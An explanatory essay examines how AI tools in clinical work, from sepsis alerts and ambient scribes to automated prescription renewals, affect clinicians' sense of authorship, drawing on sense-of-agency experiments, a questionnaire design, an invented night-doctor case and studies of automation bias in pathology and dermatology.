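# How AI in clinical workflows changes clinicians' sense of authorship over their decisions

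## Where AI enters clinical work and what it means to author a decision

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores, suggested diagnoses or suggested orders. Hospitals have used statistical forms of it for decades. Language models now also draft text that clinicians used to write alone, such as visit notes and replies to patients' messages. The output of these tools often reaches clinicians before they have formed a view of the patient. This raises the question of whether clinicians still author their decisions, meaning that they form them, can give the reasons for them and regard them as their own. A doctor who works all day with alerts and drafts might still see the decisions as hers, or she might come to see herself as the operator of a system that produces them.

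*Understanding the AI Wave* (2025), a brief by Biro and Salvador for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a change in the clinician's role "from decision-maker to AI reviewer". Clinicians now accept, reject or revise what software has produced instead of starting from nothing. This is a claim about how the work is arranged, not about how clinicians see themselves within it, which is much harder to measure.

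### The points of entry

Risk alerts come from programs in the electronic health record that scan vital signs and laboratory results for dangerous patterns. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI inside the record in 2024. About nine in ten of those used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, and fewer than half used it to recommend treatments. Only 51% of the hospitals answered the survey, though the researchers weighted the results to correct for that.

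Some AI software marks suspicious areas on images for radiologists or reads electrocardiograms. Other software proposes a diagnosis or an order, or comments on a plan the clinician has entered. Drafting tools include ambient scribes, which write the clinical note from the audio of a consultation, and programs that write discharge instructions or replies to patients.

The newest systems are agents, which propose or take a step in care. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) presents one that proposes orders from a fixed set of options and records the evidence available at each stage, so that a clinician can approve, modify or reject the order. Its evaluation used past cases, so how clinicians would treat the proposals is unknown. An agent is already in use in Utah, where patients have been able to renew some prescriptions since January 2026 through Doctronic, an AI service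 for which the state has waived certain rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that company physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewals go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The software then works alone, except where its own rules require a clinician. But of 2,317 requests between January and September, the AI completed fewer than 600. Utah approved three more pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review, as Vaidya reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026).

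For individual doctors the best recent figures come from the American Medical Association (AMA), a national physicians' organisation, which surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. The headline number was 81%, and the association's press release, AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), presented it as the share who use AI in their practices. That is too generous. According to AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) itself, 72% named at least one use, and another 9% were unsure which tools their practice offered. The seven commonest uses were these:

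| Use in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

The figures are self-reported, and the association changed its list of uses between the two surveys, so the growth is approximate. Still, far more doctors say they use AI to read and write than to diagnose. The table omits risk alerts, although most hospitals run them. A physician may not think she "incorporates" an alert into her practice if the hospital switched it on for everybody. If so, surveys of doctors undercount the tools that doctors didn't ask for, which are the ones most likely to reach them before they have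 formed their own judgement.

### Four parts of authorship

*Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, an article on AI in gastroenterology, describes traditional medical ethics as assuming that decisions originate with identifiable professionals who can explain them, justify them and accept responsibility for them. Under this assumption, authorship is a single thing. When AI is part of the workflow, it helps to separate four aspects of authorship: causing the decision, being able to give reasons for it, feeling that it is one's own, and answering for it.

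A doctor can cause an order in a thin or a thick sense. She causes it in the thin sense by clicking "sign", because the pharmacy would not have sent the drug without the click. She causes it in the thick sense if the content also came from her assessment, so that a different assessment would have led to a different order.

Giving the reasons for a decision means explaining why it was right for this patient, which takes more than repeating the AI's output. The clearest example of workers being unable to give reasons comes from banking. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they worked with. Bank staff had to answer to customers for loan refusals issued by an automated system, often with little idea of the reasons. The six physicians in the sample were in a better position because the AI flagged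 or suggested and they made the final decision.

Psychologists study the feeling of ownership through the sense of agency, the experience of causing one's actions and their effects. This feeling seems to depend on whether the person or the AI goes first. *PeerPen* (2026) tested a writing assistant with people who give peer support in online mental health forums. Those who wrote a reply and then had the AI strengthen it described a collaboration, which one of them put at about half and half. Another participant, who had started from the AI's text, felt like an editor of somebody else's work. The participants were not clinicians, and they were writing supportive messages rather than prescribing treatment, so these findings may not apply to clinical decisions.

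Evidence from clinicians is thinner still. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study in working clinics, one clinician without the AI tool wrote that "the treatment depends on me", while the group with the tool described the record system as an active partner. Only 23 clinicians in one group and 36 in the other answered. The contrast is also easy to overstate, since one of the AI users credited the system with helping "me" to make the correct judgement. This describes the system as a good adviser and leaves the judgement with the clinician.

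Answering for a decision means having to justify it and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Clinicians mostly accept that this responsibility stays with them. The German general-practice trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* agreed strongly that responsibility could not pass to a language model, and that "the LLM said so" was no justification. They also described relief when the model supported them, and several thought the mismatch between their felt and actual responsibility could be misleading. A British doctor in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* pointed to their own signature on treatment orders, then asked how much of the blame for wrong advice should fall on the developers.

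It can also become unclear who answers for a decision. When a physician wrongly renews a prescription, a named person with a licence and an insurer is answerable for the error. Nonalgorithmic, citing an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, reports that under Utah's automated renewals, responsibility is spread across the developer, a contracted physician who reviewed an earlier batch, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

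Physicians tend to frame their demand in terms of control. In a survey by Sermo, a network for doctors, 99% said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. Final authority guarantees that a doctor causes the decision in a thin sense and is answerable for it, but she can hold that authority all day without forming a single decision herself. Authorship doesn't guarantee a good decision either. The same eMarketer article summarises a *JAMA* paper by Vinod Khosla, Neal Khosla, Ezekiel Emanuel and others, who argue that AI alone could come to outperform both physicians and physicians using AI. If they are right, keeping the doctor as author will sometimes make decisions less accurate, and the case for it has to rest partly on something other than accuracy.

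### User posture, discretion and ethical posture

A clinician takes the user posture when she treats a decision as something the system produced and she operated, checked or passed on. She still causes the decision in the thin sense and still answers for it, but she looks to the system for the reasons and does not regard the result as hers. A clinician can use AI heavily without taking this posture. A radiologist who reads every scan with software, and can say why she agreed with each mark, still has all four parts of authorship.

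Discretion is a clinician's freedom, both under the rules and in practice, to depart from a recommendation or protocol for a particular patient. It affects whether she causes a decision in the thick sense, because her assessment can only make a difference if she is free to act on it. Even when the rules allow her to depart from a recommendation, doing so can be burdensome in practice. Lee and colleagues distinguish workplaces where people expect a professional to evaluate and overrule the AI from workplaces where its output is the default. In the second kind, a recruiting director told them, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The physicians they interviewed were not expected to defend such choices, but a hospital can create that expectation just by requiring clinicians to fill in a text box explaining why they overrode the AI.

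Ethical posture is a clinician's attitude towards a decision and the patient it affects, including her willingness to justify the decision, answer for it and regret it. This willingness is different from the obligation to answer. A court or licensing board can hold her to account whatever she feels, but nobody can make her regard a harm as something she did.

### An invented case: the night doctor and the sepsis alert

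The following case is invented. Just after 3 a.m., a doctor covering several wards opens the chart of a 70-year-old woman who was admitted two days ago with heart failure. Her temperature is 38.6 °C and her pulse is 115. An alert for possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, fills the screen. The order set below it has every box already ticked, for blood cultures, a lactate test, a broad-spectrum antibiotic and a large volume of intravenous fluid. One click signs everything. To untick an item or close the alert, the doctor must choose a reason from a list. The software has also drafted a note stating that the doctor assessed the patient, judged sepsis likely and began treatment. The doctor has not yet seen the patient, and giving a lot of fluid quickly can be dangerous in heart failure.

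| What the doctor does | Causing | Reasons | Feeling | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the alert | Nothing decided yet, but the software has set the question | None yet | None yet | She must now respond |
| Signs the full order set from her desk | Thin sense only | The alert's criteria, nothing about this patient | Uncertain | Hers |
| Examines the patient, keeps the antibiotic, unticks the fluid | Thick sense | Her own | Probably hers | Hers |
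| Fills in the override box | Thick sense | Her own, though the record shows the nearest item on the list | Could strengthen or weaken | Hers, with the departure on file |
| Signs the drafted note unread | Thin sense only | The software's, in her voice | Uncertain | Hers |

The entries under "Feeling" are guesses, since only the doctor could report what she felt. The last column hardly changes, because she answers for the outcome whether she spent twenty minutes at the bedside or two seconds at the desk. Suppose she signs everything and fluid builds up in the patient's lungs. She may tell the family "I gave her too much fluid", or she may tell them that the protocol calls for fluid. The two answers reflect different ethical postures, even though her liability could be the same.

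Most elements of the invented alert exist in practice. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) describes an alert at Penn State's medical centre in Hershey that appeared whenever a clinician opened the chart of an adult who met its criteria. The clinician could carry on to the chart, open an "advisor" with treatment orders, or document why the patient did not need treatment. The invented alert is stricter because it removes the first option. The mismatch between real and listed reasons also has a basis in Hershey, where about a third of the trainees who found the tools unhelpful asked for the menu to include an option to record that the patient was already receiving treatment for sepsis.

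The Hershey trainees' responses also suggest that clinicians don't necessarily follow a prompt. Of the 80 who knew the alert, nine had ever used the advisor, and 50 complained of excessive alerts. Only 13.7% of those invited responded, so trainees annoyed by the alerts may be over-represented. But clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* also bypassed the alert when it conflicted with their own assessment, and they disliked having to leave the alert window to review the patient. The night doctor is at real risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself, but also of getting into the habit of closing the window without reading it, which involves no more judgement than signing.

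### What AI adds to older influences

Laboratory tests, guidelines, senior colleagues and alerts shaped doctors' decisions long before AI. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system* describes a hospital that in 2012 introduced an electronic sepsis alert with an order set, and sent its physicians weekly text messages about their compliance. The invented case could have happened there, except for the drafted note and the compulsory reason.

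Some physicians see AI as continuous with older tools. In *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, one likened AI readings of heart traces to laboratory results, which a doctor has to verify. The comparison works for a number such as a lactate level, which the doctor must still interpret, but less well for "possible sepsis, give these four things", which already includes an interpretation. A senior colleague also offers conclusions, but a junior doctor can ask her why, and she shares responsibility for the advice. Guidelines are published with their reasons, and the doctor judges whether they fit the patient. Older alerts automated that judgment crudely, with fixed thresholds. Newer systems can draw on far more of the patient's record, often without showing how they reached the result, and can then write up the reasoning in the doctor's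 name.

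## How automation changes the feeling of having decided

When software reaches a conclusion and writes the reasons for it, the doctor who signs it may or may not feel that she decided anything. Psychologists have studied the sense of agency for decades, mostly by having people press buttons and then asking them about what followed. Few of these experiments involve decisions like a doctor's, but they suggest which parts of an action make people feel that it was theirs.

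### Where the feeling comes from

For many years, the dominant explanation of how people come to feel that they caused an event was the comparator model. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts what the movement will feel like and what it will cause. The person feels that she caused the event if the feedback matches the prediction, and the feeling weakens if it doesn't. The review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) gives the example of tickling. On this account, people can't tickle themselves because the brain has predicted the touch and cancels part of the sensation.

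The model explains control over one's body better than control over outside events. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt some control over another person's movements when they heard each movement described just beforehand. Their brains had sent no command to move, so there was no prediction to compare with anything. People also report a strong sense of agency when they reach their intended goal, even if the feedback from their movements is slightly wrong.

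A later theory, cue integration, allows for such cases. It holds that the brain combines its motor predictions with other evidence, such as how well the task went and what the person knows about the machine. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) explains that, in this theory, the brain gives more weight to whichever source seems more reliable at the time.

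Some of the cues that make a decision feel like one's own arise before the person acts. In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) review research suggesting that an action feels more like one's own when it was easy to choose. In one experiment, the sense of agency was also strongest when people had the most options and weakest when they had only one. An AI recommendation could both strengthen and weaken that sense, since it makes choosing easier but draws attention to a single option. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether the night doctor in the invented sepsis case would feel more or less like the author of a pre-ticked order set.

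Psychologists also separate the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency, a distinction that Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) use in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. The feeling is an immediate sense of "I did that", which people tend to notice only when something goes wrong. The judgement comes afterwards, when a person thinks back and decides whether she caused what happened. A doctor explaining a complication to a family the next morning is making a judgement of agency, which may not match what she felt when she clicked.

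### Measuring agency through time

The simplest way to measure agency is to ask people how much control they had. But people may give the answer they think they should, especially if the outcome was bad. Researchers therefore also use intentional binding, an effect in which a voluntary action and its result seem closer together in time than they were.

In the original procedure, participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds, and they complete four blocks of trials:

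1. They press a key whenever they like, nothing follows, and they report where the hand was when they pressed.
2. They hear a tone at a random moment and report where the hand was when it sounded.
3. They press the key, a tone follows 250 milliseconds later, and they report the time of the press.
4. They do the same again but report the time of the tone.

The first two blocks provide baselines. In the last two, people tend to report the press as later than in the baseline and the tone as earlier. If one participant's press shifts 15 milliseconds later and her tone 45 milliseconds earlier, she experiences the 250-millisecond gap as 190 milliseconds, and the 60-millisecond difference is the binding. In a quicker version, participants just estimate the length of the gap, and researchers interpret shorter estimates as a stronger sense of agency. Much of the method's appeal is that people are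 unlikely to adjust an estimate in milliseconds to look responsible.

It is less clear that binding measures agency. The original argument was that the effect disappears when the movement is involuntary. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a post by researchers who tested this, describes a condition in which volunteers kept still but saw a hand press a button and felt the button. They had no intention to move, yet their binding did not differ from that of people who really pressed. In *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) compared voluntary movements, passive movements and outside events, and found that both kinds of movement shortened the perceived gap. They attribute the effect to how the brain combines sensations and predicts their timing. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object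 Perception* adds that where studies did find an effect of intention, it was rather small.

Binding is also a poor measure of individuals. According to the conference abstract *Intentional binding*, 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another had average shifts in the wrong direction for either the action or the outcome. A hospital could not use binding to find out whether a particular doctor feels like the author of her orders. Comparisons between groups of trials are more reliable, particularly if movement and timing stay the same and only the person's role changes.

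### Automating the steps before the click

The experiment closest to such a comparison used a flight simulator. For *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) recruited 13 non-pilots from the French aerospace laboratory who had no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft.

Participants watched their aircraft follow a set path until another aircraft appeared on it. Avoiding the conflict meant choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it. A light and a sound confirmed the command. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the conflict was resolved, and participants estimated the delay on a scale from zero to three seconds. They completed nine trials at each of four levels of automation, in random order. After each set of nine, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt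 they had caused the manoeuvre.

The software detected the conflict at every level. The clinical parallels in the last column are analogies and were not part of the experiment.

| Level | What the participant did | What the software added | Nearest clinical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Chose the heading, set it, pressed the button | Nothing further | An alert that leaves the orders to the doctor |
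| Automatic decision | Set the heading shown, pressed the button | Chose the heading | A recommendation that the doctor enters as an order |
| Automatic decision and setting | Pressed the button | Chose and set the heading | A pre-ticked order set that needs one click |
| Full automation | Watched | Chose, set and engaged the heading | A prescription renewal without a clinician |

With every step up in automation, participants judged the delay longer and gave themselves less credit for the manoeuvre. Both effects were large, with a partial eta squared (a measure of effect size from 0 to 1) of 0.69 for the delay estimates and 0.79 for the ratings.

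The drop at full automation is unsurprising, because participants pressed nothing and judged the gap between the green light and the result. The first three levels are more informative, because agency fell from each level to the next even though all three ended with the same press and the same range of delays. What people did before the press affected how they experienced its result. If the same holds in hospitals, a doctor who signs a pre-ticked order set should feel less like its author than one who composed the orders, even though both finish with the same click.

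The study has other limitations besides its small sample. For the explicit measure, participants rated how far they had caused the manoeuvre, and they did contribute less at higher levels of automation, so the ratings partly describe the task. Berberian and colleagues also found an average correlation of −0.84 between the two measures within individuals. But each correlation rested on four pairs of values, and both measures moved steadily with automation, so a strong correlation was hard to avoid. Automation did not significantly affect the estimates at the shortest delay. The doubts about binding also apply here, because someone who has just worked out a heading may attend to the result differently from someone who has only pressed a button.

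### Steady decline or sudden drop

Other kinds of automation leave the sense of agency intact for much longer. In two experiments with 30 people each, Ueda and colleagues asked participants to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar with a joystick, while software reduced their errors by a fixed percentage. After each trial of about 17 seconds, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had felt and how well they had done. The researchers did not tell them about the software's help.

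Participants felt more in control when the software removed 33% of the error than when they had no help. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, their sense of control did not differ significantly from the level without help. It fell below that level at 95%, and fell further when the cursor followed the target by itself. Throughout, participants rated their own performance much higher than they did without help. The researchers suggest that people treated success as evidence of control until the mismatch between hand and cursor became too large to overlook.

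So agency fell at every step in one experiment and only near full automation in the other. One likely reason is that the programs took over different things. In the simulator, the software's first step was to choose the heading. In the tracking task, the researchers had already set the goal, so the software only improved the execution. Participants in the tracking task also moved the joystick continuously, whereas those in the simulator took at most a few brief actions. Concealing the help may also have mattered, although Ueda and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people credited themselves with the improvement even when they knew about the help.

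A clinician's sense of authorship may therefore depend less on how much of the work software does than on which part it does. A program that checks the arithmetic in a doctor's own treatment plan resembles the tracking task, while one that supplies the plan before she has examined the patient resembles the simulator. In the tracking task, people felt as much control when software removed 90% of their error as when they had no help. A clinician might likewise feel that a decision was hers even when her own assessment contributed very little to it.

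### Orders, suggestions and instructions

Software that proposes a treatment narrows a doctor's choice without removing it. Experiments on coercion show what happens at the extreme. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) let participants earn extra money by pressing a key that either took money from another participant or gave that person a painful electric shock. Sometimes participants chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter stood beside them and told them what to do. A tone followed each keypress, and participants judged the delay to be 437 milliseconds on average under orders and 370 when they chose freely. In a second experiment with shocks, they rated their responsibility at 87% when free and 35% under orders. The effect on perceived time did not depend on whether participants were ordered to harm or to refrain.

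A follow-up, *Only giving orders?* by Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), tested whether the lost agency passes to the person in command. Volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim. Agents again judged the gap to be longer when they had to obey, but commanders' estimates were almost the same whether they gave the orders or only watched. Commanders still rated their own responsibility at about 82%. Either they felt a responsibility that binding doesn't capture, or they gave the answer they thought a commander should give.

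Clinical recommendations are more like one condition in the study's second experiment, in which an instruction appeared on the agent's screen but the agent was free to ignore it. Agents in this condition rated their responsibility at 83%, compared with 37% when they had to comply. The loss of felt responsibility therefore came mostly from having to follow the instruction rather than from seeing it first. How closely a real alert resembles the optional instruction depends on how easily clinicians can depart from it, which depends on how much discretion they have as well as on the software's design.

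Didion and colleagues studied people who give the instruction rather than receive it. In their second online experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, participants pressed a key, the computer said "left" or "right", and a game character moved that way to win or lose points. In some trials participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In others they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. Binding occurred between the keypress and the computer's voice but not between the voice and the character's movement, however specific the instruction had been. When asked directly, though, participants mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction and that they hadn't when the computer had picked it.

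The missing binding is less striking than it sounds, because the second interval began with the computer's voice rather than the participant's action. The judgements are more useful here. A doctor who signs an order also starts a chain of events that others complete when a pharmacist dispenses the drug and a nurse gives it. She is like someone pressing an arrow key if she specified the treatment, and closer to someone pressing the space bar if she approved whatever was on the screen, though a treatment recommendation is far from random. The researchers recommend designs that make people stop and reflect on their responsibility, but did not test any.

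### How far the experiments apply to clinicians

None of these experiments put clinicians in charge of a patient's care. The participants were laboratory staff, young adults and online volunteers, and nearly all the tasks had effects within a few seconds. By contrast, an antibiotic takes hours to work, and the patient might have improved without it. Doctors also have training, a legal duty and a relationship with the patient, any of which could change their feeling of having decided.

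Expertise could strengthen or weaken a doctor's sense of authorship. A doctor with her own view of a patient can compare a recommendation with it, which the novices in the simulator largely could not do. But she may also see the same kind of alert thousands of times, and none of these experiments tested the effect of months of repetition. The results give reason to expect clinicians to feel less like authors when software makes the choice itself, but they are not enough to estimate how much less, or how many clinicians would notice.

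### Decision-level agency

Part of the difficulty is that keypress experiments start too late to measure the experience of deciding. In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) separates three levels of agency. Outcome-level agency is the experience of causing effects in the world, action-level agency is the experience of controlling one's own movements, and decision-level agency is the experience of having originated and committed to a decision, whether or not any movement follows. Kong treats deciding as an action in its own right and argues that researchers have almost never measured decision-level agency separately.

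This fits clinical AI much better. A doctor who signs a pre-ticked order set controls her finger and knows that her click will send the antibiotic, so her action-level and outcome-level agency could be intact. But the software may have taken over the earlier step of choosing the antibiotic. Some clinical decisions also involve no action. A doctor who decides to withhold an antibiotic and review the patient in an hour has made a serious decision without doing anything that a binding experiment could time.

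Kong gives the example of AI diagnostic tools that steer a clinician's choice of treatment. Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's ratings of having originated and committed to a choice, while measures based on outcomes stay the same. The proposed experiment would compare choices that people generate themselves with choices they adopt after an AI agent has strongly suggested them. This is still a hypothesis, and the nearest evidence is one PeerPen participant's comment about feeling like an editor when writing.

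The prediction could also fail, troublingly, if a suggestion that arrives just before a decision comes to feel like the clinician's own idea. Hearing a movement described in advance similarly gave people a feeling of control over someone else's body. Kong worries that AI can shape an intention while the user still feels in control of the action. If it can also shape the feeling of having decided, clinicians could report full decision-level agency over choices that software had steered. A high rating would then show that the decision felt like theirs, whether or not their own assessment had affected it.

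### A scale for clinicians

Measuring decision-level agency in practice means asking people about it. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025), in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, knew of no validated instrument for the sense of agency in clinical decision-making, so they wrote a questionnaire of 22 statements. Users rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree) or mark it as not applicable. Nine statements concern influence (how far the user felt steered or constrained by the system), seven concern ownership (whether the decision felt like the user's own), and six concern responsibility for the outcome. Some are worded in reverse to catch people who agree with everything.

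The researchers designed the scale for a study comparing ordinary diagnostic software with versions that present two competing diagnoses. In the study, medical students and clinicians work through ten written cases. The researchers were still collecting data when they published the design, and no results or validation seem to have appeared since. It is therefore unknown whether answers fall into three separate dimensions, or whether the scores predict how clinicians behave.

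Even so, the statements help describe the night doctor more precisely. The answers below are invented. One doctor signs the full sepsis order set from her desk, and the other examines the patient and removes the fluid order.

| Dimension | Statement, quoted or paraphrased | Signs from her desk | Examines, removes the fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | "I regard the decisions I reached through the system as entirely my own" | Disagree | Agree |
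| Ownership, reversed | "The decisions felt as though they belong more to the system than to me" | Agree | Disagree |
| Responsibility | Others will hold me accountable for bad results, not the system | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Responsibility | It is my job to evaluate the recommendations critically | Agree | Strongly agree |
| Influence | "The system restricted my ability to decide as I wanted" | Disagree | Agree |
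| Influence, reversed | "I found it easy to ignore the system's advice when I wanted" | Not applicable | Disagree |

The doctor at the desk can score high on responsibility and low on ownership without contradicting herself. She knows that her name is on the order and that she was supposed to check it, but the treatment doesn't feel like her idea. She has the user posture and fully accepts blame. The wording of the scale makes this combination more likely, because several of the responsibility statements concern duties, liability or how other people will treat her, and she could agree with all of those just from knowing the rules. Only one of the six statements directly addresses whether following the system's advice made her feel less responsible, and it may be the most revealing.

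*ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a study of people using AI to prepare for a negotiation, counted feeling responsible for the content as part of psychological ownership, so its ownership score could not reveal a gap between the two. Outside observers may not separate ownership from responsibility either. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) gave 300 adults one of three accounts of a legal decision that had gone wrong. As the AI's role grew from searching documents to doing most of the analysis, ratings of the human reviewer's ownership fell from 5.7 to 3.9 out of 7, and ratings of the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9. The accounts stated how much authority the reviewer had, which probably encouraged the two ratings to move together. Still, a doctor who expects everyone to hold her fully responsible for an AI-assisted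 decision may be wrong about lay people.

Influence scores need the most careful interpretation. The doctor who examined the patient ran into the software's constraints when she removed the fluid, but the doctor who signed everything never tested them and may report that the system hardly restricted her. A low score could therefore mean that the tool leaves clinicians free or that they have stopped trying to depart from it. Telling these apart would require records of what clinicians did as well as what they felt.

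## Automation bias: how recommendations displace independent judgement

A clinician who never resists a system's advice may not notice how much it influences her, so many researchers observe what clinicians do instead of asking them. They give clinicians wrong advice and count how many follow it. Most of these experiments find some automation bias, but its size varies widely, and some doctors make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice.

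### How advice comes to stand

A computer's advice can prevail without anyone deciding to trust it. In the invented sepsis case, the alert reached the night doctor before she had seen the patient, so sepsis was the first explanation she considered. She would then tend to look for findings that bear on sepsis and give less thought to the heart failure. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an argument from aviation research that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they already have.

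Narrower attention often helps. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. With AI support, they detected cancer more accurately and spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This narrower focus becomes dangerous when the software misses a cancer.

Checking the advice also takes effort, and how much depends on the task. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it. A doctor who wants to check a diagnosis written in fluent prose has to do much of the reasoning she would need to reach her own. If she is busy, she may let the advice stand only because she hasn't looked for a reason to reject it.

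In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that pathology experts relied on AI more when they were rushed. The study asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate beside each image. The experts had limited time for half of the images. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct estimates more often, but when they did so under time pressure, their answers ended up further from the truth.

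### What counts as automation bias

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which someone follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The night doctor would make a commission error if she gave her patient a large volume of fluid because the order set included it. She would make an omission error if she missed sepsis in another patient on her wards because she took the lack of an alert as reassurance.

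The absence of an alert can be very poor evidence that a patient doesn't have a condition. Sánchez cites an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert system that hundreds of US hospitals had installed. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were for patients without sepsis. Clinicians had used it routinely without anyone recognising how badly it performed, because each of them saw only one patient's alert at a time.

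Anchoring is a related effect, in which the first piece of information someone receives has too much influence on the final judgement. For numerical estimates, researchers often measure it with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells are tumour, sees the AI's estimate of 60%, and settles on 50%. Her weight of advice is her 10-point shift divided by the 20-point gap between the two estimates, or 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the AI and 1 if she had adopted its figure. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway is usually rational if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way. In their experiment, the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate.

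The weight of advice can be high whether the advice is right or wrong. Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias more strictly, counting only cases in which an expert's first answer was correct, the AI's was wrong, and the expert abandoned the correct answer. The rate was about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range that earlier studies found in other specialties. AI support still improved the experts' performance overall.

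Even this test does not prove that an expert was careless. If the software is usually more accurate than she is, following it can be sensible, even though it will sometimes lead her into a mistake. Her reliance is justified when she has good reason to think the advice is more likely to be right than her own view in cases of this kind. Automation bias means deferring to the software more than those reasons support, or deferring to it instead of making an easy check. An observer who sees only the wrong answer can't tell whether her reliance was justified or biased.

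When a clinician agrees with wrong advice, an observer may be unable to tell whether the advice had any effect. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The software produced diagnoses every time but displayed them in only some of the consultations. When its suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. The difference was not statistically significant, and most of the matches could have been the doctors' own mistakes. A study that records agreement with wrong advice therefore needs a comparison with what the same clinicians would have decided without it.

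### A worked example: citations and 736 decisions

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had that information. They recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries and gave each of them 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians went through the same steps for every question:

1. They chose an answer on their own.
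2. They saw the answer chosen by CORA, a language model that searches guidelines and a textbook, along with the passages it cited.
3. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer.
4. They kept their first answer or changed it.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% (521 of 736 answers) to 82.6% (608 of 736). They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

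Average accuracy doesn't show how the physicians used the advice, so Chanda and colleagues calculated two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians adopted CORA's answer when their own was wrong and CORA's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when it was right and CORA's was wrong. Ideal use would bring both to 100%. A physician who copied every answer from CORA would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

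| Starting position and good response | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopts its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: keeps own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

The physicians resisted wrong advice in about two-thirds of cases, so they were not simply copying CORA. But their resistance depended on whether they thought the cited passages supported its answer. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that no passage supported CORA's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. (The 23 cases in this second group are not the 23 answers that changed from right to wrong across the whole study.) A passage about the right disease or drug can look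 like proof of a wrong answer, though no passage could really have established one.

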